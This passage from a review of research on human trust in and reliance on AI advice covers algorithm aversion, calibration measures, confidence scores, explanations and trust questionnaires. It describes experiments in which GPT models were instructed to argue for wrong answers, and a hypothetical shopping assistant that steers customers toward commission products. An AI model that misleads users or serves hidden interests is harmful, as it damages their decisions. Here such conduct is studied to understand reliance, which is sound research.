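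*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also replicates the effect of adjustable output, even where people could change the results by only a few per cent. In the same paper, influence over an algorithm's design helped much less. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, confirmed the effect of adjustable output only in part and describe problems in reproducing it. Choosing which algorithm to train reduced aversion, but choosing its input factors did not. Combining control over the training with control over the output worked no better than either alone. Control over a system's design therefore reduces aversion less dependably than control over its output.

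Letting people adjust forecasts had a smaller effect on whether they chose the algorithm when Sele and Chugunova offered another person's forecasts as the alternative. Their 292 participants predicted test ranks, as in the original experiments, and knew that the algorithm and the person were equally accurate on average. When participants had to submit the forecasts unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time, so they showed no aversion to it. When they could adjust the forecasts from either source, that share rose by 7 percentage points. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could make adjustments (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

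Their extra confidence was misplaced, because the adjustments made the forecasts worse. This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people did better when they could adjust, but the two studies made different comparisons. In the original experiments, people who rejected the model used their own forecasts, which were much less accurate than the model's, even after adjustments had made the model's forecasts slightly worse. In Sele and Chugunova's study, everyone started from a forecast of similar quality and could only make it better or worse.

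In Bohlen's study, participants who could not adjust the model's predictions were off by 128 bikes on average, because so many of them ignored the model. Those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes were off by 110, and those who always saw the predictions and could change them freely were off by 100. The model alone was off by about 80. An employer whose staff would otherwise ignore a good model should let them adjust its predictions a little, but an employer whose staff already follow it may lose accuracy by allowing adjustments.

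### The technology acceptance model

Choosing a model for 20 forecasts is a very short form of adoption. Researchers who study longer adoption at work and at home often use the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. It holds that people take up a technology mainly because they think it will help them do something better (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). These beliefs lead people to form an intention to use the technology, in many versions by way of a favourable attitude, and the intention leads to use. Ease of use also adds to usefulness, since a nurse gets more out of scheduling software if its menus are easy to navigate.

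The original model leaves out risk and intentions. The nurse may find the software useful and easy to use but refuse it because she thinks managers will use it to cut her hours. Later researchers therefore added trust to the model. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) describes a distinction between functional trust, which concerns competence and reliability, and human-like trust, which concerns empathy and intentions. These correspond roughly to Lee and See's performance and purpose.

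It is less clear where trust belongs in the sequence. It could come first, because a forecast that nobody believes is useless however good it is. It could also come later, as in research on insurance chatbots, cited by Guidi and colleagues, in which usefulness and ease of interaction increased trust. A questionnaire that measures everything at once can't settle the order, and the answers may mostly reflect whether someone likes AI. In Guidi and colleagues' own experiment, people with a better general attitude to AI gave higher ratings for trust, willingness to follow the system's output, willingness to recommend it and openness about using it.

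The last link, from intending to use a system to actually using it, is the weakest. Many studies measure only intention, because asking people whether they would use a system is far cheaper than following them for a year. People risk nothing by answering and don't have to act on what they say. Dietvorst's participants at least staked a bonus on their choice. Anthropic's logs record what people did over hundreds of sessions, but not what they believed.

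### Labels and stories about AI

If beliefs about goodwill affect adoption, a company or government might try to encourage it by calling a system trustworthy. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested the effect of this label on 478 people in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. Half read guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and half for "reliable AI". All then judged three imagined scenarios involving AI that assists drivers and answered eight questions based on the technology acceptance model.

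The label did not significantly change responses to the scenarios. The two groups considered the AI about equally accountable and blameworthy when things went wrong, and were about equally confident that they could drive with it and learn to use it. Their average ratings differed by less than a tenth of a point on five-point scales. Overall acceptance scores did not differ significantly either.

Two of the eight individual questions did show a difference. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that such technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003) and that learning to use them would be easy (p = 0.048). With eight questions, a result like the second will often occur by chance. It also fits badly with the responses to the scenarios, where the same group was, if anything, slightly less confident about learning to use the system.

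The first result is statistically stronger, but the guidelines for trustworthy AI said that it should "care about ethical norms". Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants who then agreed that AI cares may have been repeating what they had just read. A change in perceived goodwill should also have affected answers about whether the AI would serve the user's best interests and whether it would refrain from abusing its advantage over her, but neither answer changed significantly.

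The label also did not make participants more willing to use the technology. The 95% range for that question is fairly wide, with the odds of a more favourable answer anywhere from about a third lower to a quarter higher, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But a label that raises perceived goodwill on one question and changes no decision is of little use to a manufacturer. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and governments would lose nothing by saying "reliable" instead, a change that philosophers such as Ryan would welcome.

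Guidi and colleagues used short narratives instead of a label. Their 280 Italian participants read about the history of AI, its technical abilities, or how to make tiramisu. They then imagined using six AI systems that either made recommendations or generated content for medicine, insurance or personal relationships.

People who read either text about AI did not trust it significantly more than people who read the recipe. Willingness to follow the system's output came closest to showing an effect, averaging 4.51 out of 7 after the technical text, 4.30 after the recipe and 4.25 after the history. Those differences could easily be due to chance, and a rough calculation suggests that any increase from the technical text was less than half a point. What the system was used for mattered more. People trusted AI most for insurance, less for medicine and least for relationships, and they preferred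 systems that recommend over systems that generate.

These narratives had a weak effect, whereas in Pataranutaporn's experiment a description of a chatbot's motives changed how people rated it. Those participants were told about the particular chatbot they were about to use, and then talked to it. Guidi's participants read about AI in general and never used a system, and a history of the field gives no reason to think that an insurance program is on the customer's side. A description may change a user's opinion only if it is about the system she is using and gives her something to look for in its behaviour.

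## Matching reliance to what a system can do

When a description changes a user's opinion of a system, it helps the user only if the new opinion is more accurate. Someone who comes to trust a poor medical chatbot, for example, is worse off. Researchers therefore study how closely people's trust and reliance match what a system can do.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's ability, as when a radiologist believes that a scan-reading program is right 80% of the time and it is. Appropriate reliance concerns single decisions. It means following the program when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. If nothing about a scan shows whether the program has misread it, the radiologist may sensibly follow it every time, including on the one scan in five that it gets wrong. Her reliance on those scans is inappropriate even though her trust is calibrated. A colleague might wrongly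 think the program no better than a coin toss, yet check every scan so carefully that he accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. His reliance is appropriate even though his trust is poorly calibrated.

The radiologist lacks something close to what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Her trust would have better resolution if she trusted the program less on blurred scans, where it does worse, and more on clear ones.

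Researchers often blur these terms. Some of the definitions that Mehrotra and colleagues collected treat "appropriate trust" as a match between belief and ability. Another measures behaviour, as the share of tasks in which people used a model's answer when it was right and not when it was wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues also call trust "warranted" only when a system's trustworthiness has caused it. A shopper who trusts a good online shop because its website looks polished may have calibrated trust, but only by luck, since she would have trusted a bad shop with the same website.

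### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that many later studies use. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. A person answers each question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The measures are:

relative AI reliance = times she switches to the right answer ÷ times she was wrong and the advice was right

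relative self-reliance = times she keeps her right answer ÷ times she was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose she makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with these results:

| Before she sees the advice | Decisions | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only she is right | 10 | holds firm in 6 | 6 |
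| Both are wrong | 10 | keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance (18/30) and relative self-reliance (6/10) are both 0.6. The advice raised her accuracy from 60% to 74%, but the AI alone would have scored 80%.

If the two measures stayed equal, she would have to raise both above 0.75 to beat the AI. Resisting wrong advice more often would not be enough by itself. Even if she held firm in all 10 decisions where only she was right, she would score only 78%, because she would still reject good advice 12 times.

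The two measures need to be read together. Someone who followed the AI in a random 60% of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 0.4. The two add up to 1 on average for anyone who follows advice at random, however often they follow it. In the example they add up to 1.2, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much.

Measuring reliance this way requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which users of most real systems don't have to do. Answering first might make them think harder or defend their first answer. But in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered first were about as accurate as those who saw the AI's recommendation with the question.

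### Three ways of scoring the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments published up to 2025 and found three views of what appropriate reliance is. Ten of the experiments take what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. Ten take the "appropriateness" view, which uses Schemmer's two measures. The other two take the "dominance" view, which considers whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. Each view labels the 100 decisions differently:

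| Decisions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50: both right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| 18: switches to right advice | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| 12: rejects right advice | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 6: resists wrong advice | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
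| 4: gives in to wrong advice | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| 10: both wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

The views differ most on the 10 decisions in which both were wrong. On the traditional view, she over-relied in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 70%. But she had already made the same mistake in 10 of those 14 before she saw the advice. The appropriateness view leaves these 10 out and counts only the 4 of the 10 remaining cases in which wrong advice misled her. An employer who read only the 70% figure might train staff to be more suspicious of the AI, even though this person's most common mistake is rejecting good advice.

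The appropriateness view has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out any harm the AI does by agreeing. For example, a doctor with a doubtful diagnosis might have ordered another test if the program had not confirmed it. The dominance view counts these cases, but its labels are confusing. A person who sensibly switches to the right answer is labeled as showing "beneficial over-reliance".

Most of the evidence for all three views comes from people with little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The tasks also had fixed right answers, but people often ask a chatbot for a letter or a plan, which can be partly good.

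### Following too rarely or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to be relying on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of her mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

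Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as the probability that she takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. In the example, she and the AI disagree 40 times and she follows it 22 times, so her reliance level is 0.55.

They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. Suppose the details of each case are enough to show who is right. The comparison has four steps:

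1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which is 80 right answers.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. She follows the AI in the 30 disagreements where it is right and keeps her own answer in the other 10, for a total of 90.
3. A second ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI exactly 22 times, as the real person did, but chooses the best 22. She gets all 22 right, and 10 of the remaining 18, for a total of 82.
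4. The real person scored 74.

The gap between 90 and 82 comes from following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The gap between 82 and 74 comes from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each gap by the 10 points between the benchmark and the baseline, so both losses here are 0.8. She would gain as much from choosing her cases better as from following the AI at the right rate.

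If the details of the cases gave no clue about who was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in every disagreement and score 80. Under the usual definition, 10 of those decisions would count as over-reliance, even though the decision-maker could not have done better. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoffs rather than in numbers of mistakes, so choosing the slightly less reliable of two nearly equal answers adds very little to the measured loss.

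Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments changed what some of them seemed to show. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good.

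In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by combining their judgments with the AI's. So no explanation could have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

People need information about whether advice is good to tell good advice from bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to advice with and without this information. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again.

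In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers counted how many participants adopted its answer to the last question.

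| Did participants learn the right answer after each conversation? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (first experiment, 123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No (second experiment, 128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Yes (third experiment) | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| No (third experiment) | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The third experiment is the best test because it randomly assigned people to learn the answers or not. About half of its 420 participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the table shows only the conversations. Participants who learned the answers adjusted to the assistant's record, while those who did not showed no significant adjustment. For the second group, a rough calculation gives a range from 30 percentage points less agreement with the reliable assistant to 10 points more. They may therefore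 have adjusted slightly, but the effect of learning the answers was clearly larger.

Participants had answered the last question in the third experiment correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Two thirds of them still gave up the right answer because of advice from the assistant with a perfect record. Their trust in it was reasonable on the evidence they had, but it made them worse at resisting the assistant's first mistake. Someone who matches her trust to a system's record can therefore have high relative AI reliance and low relative self-reliance.

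People who never learned the answers could still partly tell when the assistant was wrong. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, they adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They rejected many false claims but did not come to distrust the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

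Trust also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the assistant, now the newer GPT-5, persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for a human adviser. This left little room for a good record to raise that figure. On the last question, agreement with GPT-5 was 55% when it had previously been right half the time and 90% when it had always been right. For human advisers, the corresponding rise from 45% to 51% was not significant. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, and their poor explanations may have undermined the effect of a good record.

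Participants had no money at stake and had only five short conversations with the assistant. The assistant's errors were also deliberate, and unintentional errors might be easier or harder to spot. But the participants who were told the correct answers had unusually good conditions for learning, because they got the answers immediately and from a reliable source. A user who takes a chatbot's advice about her diet or career may wait years for a result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

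### Confidence scores

A system can also help its user by showing a confidence score with each answer. This works only if the score reflects how likely the answer is to be right, and AI systems are often overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a misleading score. In each of 50 rounds, 200 people watched coloured dots move for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. They received feedback immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could learn only from the scores and the feedback.

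The AI was right half the time in all four groups. Three groups saw confidence scores that were reasonable, too high or too low, and their accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten rounds to 86–88% in the last ten. In the fourth group the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy there rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people had still not learned the pattern by the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

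Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%. In their model:

log-odds that the AI is right, in the person's view = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight she gives its confidence score. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. A person with those values would treat a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right, and a stated 10% as a 29% chance. After each round, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong her expectation was. People facing an overconfident AI can therefore learn to discount its scores, while people facing reversed scores need a negative w. Those who never learned the reversed pattern ended with a w of about 0, so they had stopped using the score but hadn't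 started reading it in reverse.

Even an accurate confidence score helps people only if they have a better option when the AI is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes research in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. People may also give the score little weight. In the question-answering study reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

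### Explanations and delays

Whether explanations help people spot an AI's errors depends on the task, according to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They might help because a wrong answer often rests on a bad argument. In the paper's first study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed at 49% when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

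Their second study compared groups of 20 people on similar puzzles, with an AI that was right in six cases out of ten. People who saw explanations, heat maps or probabilities were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did best, at 60.5%. But the researchers calculated afterwards that a simple rule would have scored 69.5%. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's. People apparently did not make full use of the information in the probabilities.

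In the third study, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5's answers, which were again right six times out of ten.

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
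| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the AI's own explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI. A written argument may be easier to check in a logic question, where the reader can test each step against the text, than in a visual puzzle. The people who read the explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although accuracy differed by up to 25 points.

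*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

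An explanation can also improve one of Schemmer's measures and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on examples were more likely to switch to right advice than people who saw explanations that highlighted features of the case. But they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made both right and wrong advice more persuasive, so they help or harm depending on how often the AI is right.

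Designers can also slow users down with "cognitive forcing" methods, which make them think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it or answer first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few methods with a positive effect on appropriate reliance. They list showing the AI's uncertainty among those with no effect. Each of these conclusions rests on one to three experiments, and the one for cognitive forcing comes from a single 2021 experiment that measured over-reliance.

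A delay that reduces over-reliance by making people reject more advice in general might also make them reject more good advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) warns that some interventions have backfired or turned over-reliance into under-reliance. A trial of a forced delay should therefore report both of Schemmer's measures and how much time the delay adds.

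People also need to know how good they are at the task. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. It also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people who judged their own ability more accurately relied on AI more sensibly. A radiologist who knows exactly how accurate her program is will still misuse it if she thinks she is right 95% of the time but is actually right 70% of the time.

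### Decisions without a known right answer

All these measures require somebody to know the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this makes calibration a poor guide to many decisions people now use AI for. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. A program recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. By the usual measures, she relies on the program appropriately when she takes that path, but she finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

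Benk and Sokol say that calibration rests on three assumptions, which fail in the case of a hiker deciding whether to trust a program about which path to take in fog. The first is that someone can say what the right answer is, but nobody could have told the hiker which path would be safe. The second is that the standard for judging the system is stable, but an AI adviser can change what its user wants, and with it the standard. The third is that the options and goals are fixed, but the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Asking only whether to trust the program leaves out these options.

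Some researchers borrow a distinction from decision theory between "small worlds", where people can list every possible outcome, and "large worlds", where they can't. They think calibrating reliance to what a system can do works for small worlds, but that studies often turn a large-world problem into a small one to make it measurable. They want AI systems to help people decide what their goals are and how to choose, as well as which option to take.

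Benk and Sokol argue that researchers need more than better formal measures of reliance, such as those of Guo and colleagues. They say Guo and colleagues' framework assumes known payoffs and an ideal decision-maker who updates her beliefs correctly, so it works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about.

The formal approach could account for the hiker's injury if its payoffs counted injuries as well as minutes. The advice to take the left path would then score badly, and the fault would be that the program answered too narrow a question. But somebody has to choose those payoffs, and the hiker may not have thought about shelter until it began to rain. Better measures can help when a decision has clear goals and its results are eventually known, as in a lot of medicine and forecasting. They help much less when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. *Right Advice,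 Wrong Reasons* likewise notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer.

The experiments on consistently wrong assistants suggest that decisions with no known right answer are hard for users as well as researchers. Without a right answer to check against, users get no feedback from which to learn how far to trust the system.

### Accurate beliefs about intentions

Calibration studies nearly always measure whether people judge a system's competence correctly. Most of the definitions that Mehrotra and colleagues collected refer to performance, reliability or capability. One of the few exceptions comes from philosophy and requires reasonable trust to rest on good grounds for confidence in another's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, include integrity alongside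 capability and predictability in their account of trust in rescue robots, and they also note that research on automation has concentrated on performance.

The omission matters because two systems can be equally accurate and fail for different reasons. Suppose two shopping assistants each recommend 100 products, and 90 of each one's recommendations suit the customer. The first assistant's 10 bad recommendations are scattered at random, while the second's are all among the 20 products that earn its owner a commission. A customer who thinks each is right 90% of the time has calibrated trust in both. But if she also knows about the commission, she can find all of the second assistant's bad recommendations by checking 20 products, whereas with the first she would have to check all 100. An accurate belief about whose interests a system serves can therefore help her tell good advice from bad. Guo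 and colleagues found that difficulty in making this distinction caused the largest losses in the LSAT experiment.

People may find it hard to judge an AI system's intentions from experience alone. After their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. Participants whose assistant had been wrong in all four early conversations, and who had learned this each time, gave average ratings of 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deception on a seven-point scale. They knew the assistant was unreliable but not why, and nobody had told them who was behind it or what that person stood to gain. A customer who knows who pays an adviser's commission has a better chance of guessing which advice to doubt.

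## Why trust in AI systems is hard to measure

Jones and colleagues asked people to rate the assistant's intentions. Most research on trust in AI also relies on what people report. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust with questionnaires. Because trust is an attitude, researchers can't observe it directly. They have to infer it from what people say about a system, what they do with it or how their bodies react, and all of these also have causes other than trust.

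### Questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all 12 into a single trust score.

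The original work on Jian and colleagues' trust scale was fairly weak. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales gave it 46% on their checklist for good scale design. Jian and colleagues tested single words, but it is unclear whether they tested the statements that make up the final scale. The reviewers also found no definition of trust in the paper and no test of the scale's validity.

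Later tests have had more favorable results. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four experiments in which people read short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a phone plan. They gave much higher trust scores to systems that performed well or behaved with integrity. In the first two experiments, statistical models that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. But participants didn't have to use any of the systems, and they rated their intentions straight after their trust. An intention such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" is also close in meaning to being confident in the system.

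In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the survey is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew can mislead a researcher who takes an average of 5 out of 7 as evidence that people trust a system, or trust it too much. It matters less when comparing two groups who answer the same questions, because it should raise both averages.

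Changing the scale causes other problems. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the questionnaires they use in more than half of publications, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Changing even one word may matter, because people judge a technology partly by what it is called. Researchers should therefore retest the scale after changing it, but they rarely do.

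### One score or two

Scharowski and colleagues tested their altered version, which replaced "system" with "AI". They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of an AI system that worked well and one of a system that failed.

| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers simple questions correctly | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot that gets them wrong | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Self-driving car that drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
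| Self-driving car that seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with a single score, though it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two scores and suggest that distrust is more than an absence of trust.

The averages in the table only weakly support that suggestion, because distrust rose by almost exactly as much as trust fell. The chatbot's errors lowered trust by 2.57 points and raised distrust by 2.50, and the car's failure lowered trust by 2.04 and raised distrust by 2.05. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two groups of statements, but notes that the wording may explain the split, since all the statements in one group are negative.

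Two scores might be more useful when a system performs well but its motives are doubtful, a case that none of the videos showed. For example, a claimant may find her insurer's chatbot dependable but deceptive. Her answers could average about 4, the same score as someone who has no opinion and circles 4 for every item.

The scale also measures perceived goodwill imprecisely. One statement reads "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output", so a person who doubts the company's motives and a person who has noticed arithmetic errors can give the same answer. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also introduces a three-statement version, which covers only whether people are confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. Scores on this version fell when the assistant lacked integrity, although no statement mentions integrity. The short version is therefore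 convenient for detecting changes in trust, but it can't identify their cause.

Different trust questionnaires can measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and concludes that they measure distinct constructs. One review counted 30 scales for trust in technology, yet many researchers write their own questions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) criticises this practice because nobody has validated those questions.

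### What people do with advice

Behaviour seems more objective than ratings, but the simplest measure of it, how often people agree with a system, can be badly misleading. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A doctor who never looks at its answers is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

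She agrees with the program 65% of the time without relying on it. Schemmer's two measures avoid this problem because people answer before they see the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which works like Mahmoodi and colleagues' influence score.

A doctor who changes her answer after seeing an AI system's advice may have reasons other than trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on experiments that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. In one of these experiments, Guznov and colleagues found that people relied more on a system when they had more work to do.

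Trust can be hard to infer from behavior when users have little choice. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people who use decision aids can reject one piece of advice and accept the next, whereas people who delegate a whole task, as in a driverless car, have to accept or reject the system as a whole. A passenger who stays in the car through a bad turn may not approve of it. If the car has controls, experimenters can watch whether she takes over, but that shows only when her doubts became strong enough for her to act.

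Confusing trust with reliance can also make research results look contradictory. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AI that explains its decisions, compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a program's predictions about hotel reviews and found that some explanations increased "trust". Another team used a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm and found that explanations had no effect on trust. Both results could be correct, because explanations might change how much people rely on a system without changing how much they say they trust it.

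### How far ratings and behaviour agree

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on whether people who give higher trust ratings also depend more on automation. The average correlation across people was "quite low". In a separate analysis of experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that greater reliability increased both trust ratings and dependence, but ratings rose twice as fast.

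The first finding means that trust ratings are a poor way to predict who will rely on a system most. People differ in how they use a rating scale, how much work they have and how good they think they are at the task, and these differences can hide the effect of trust. The second finding means that an improvement to the system that raises people's ratings will probably also raise their reliance, though by less.

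Measurement error can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. A standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the ratings × consistency of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and behaviour is 0.6, the trust ratings have a consistency of 0.9, and the behaviour measure has a consistency of only 0.4 because each person made just a few decisions. Researchers would then observe a correlation of 0.36. Longer experiments would help show how much of the gap between ratings and behaviour is real.

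*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between people's trust ratings and how often they switched to an AI's answer. Although these correlations appear to contradict Patton and Wickens, they describe groups of decisions, not people. The study grouped decisions from all users by the user's most recent trust rating, then compared the switching rate at each level of trust.

Grouping decisions in this way can make a modest correlation look nearly perfect. Suppose people switch in 30% of decisions when their trust is 2 out of 10, in 50% when it is 5 and in 70% when it is 8. These three averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation between trust and the average switching rate is 1. If each trust level has the same number of decisions, the correlation across single decisions is only 0.33. Trust would still matter, since it raises switching from 30% to 70%, but a researcher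 could not predict a person's next decision very well from their trust rating.

Trust ratings and reliance can also change by different amounts. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six articles and concluded that falls in reported trust do not consistently lead to similar falls in reliance. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, after people saw an AI make errors, their trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, describing a situation as risky affected stated trust more than actual reliance.

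Fike and colleagues' conclusion rests mainly on those two experiments, because most of the other articles did not measure behaviour after an error. But it is consistent with Patton and Wickens's finding that ratings change faster. It is also reasonable for someone to trust a program less and keep following it if she still thinks it is better than she is. If she would be right only 60% of the time alone, she should still follow the program after her trust in it falls from 90% to 75%.

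People can rely heavily on a source they trust little, or rarely use one they trust a lot. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), based on interviews with students and recordings of them thinking aloud, describes low trust in AI alongside high reliance on it. The students trusted human experts but relied on them less, apparently because social barriers kept them from asking for help. A student who is embarrassed to ask her lecturer a basic question, for example, may well ask a chatbot she trusts less. Interviews can't show how common this pattern is.

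### Physiological signals

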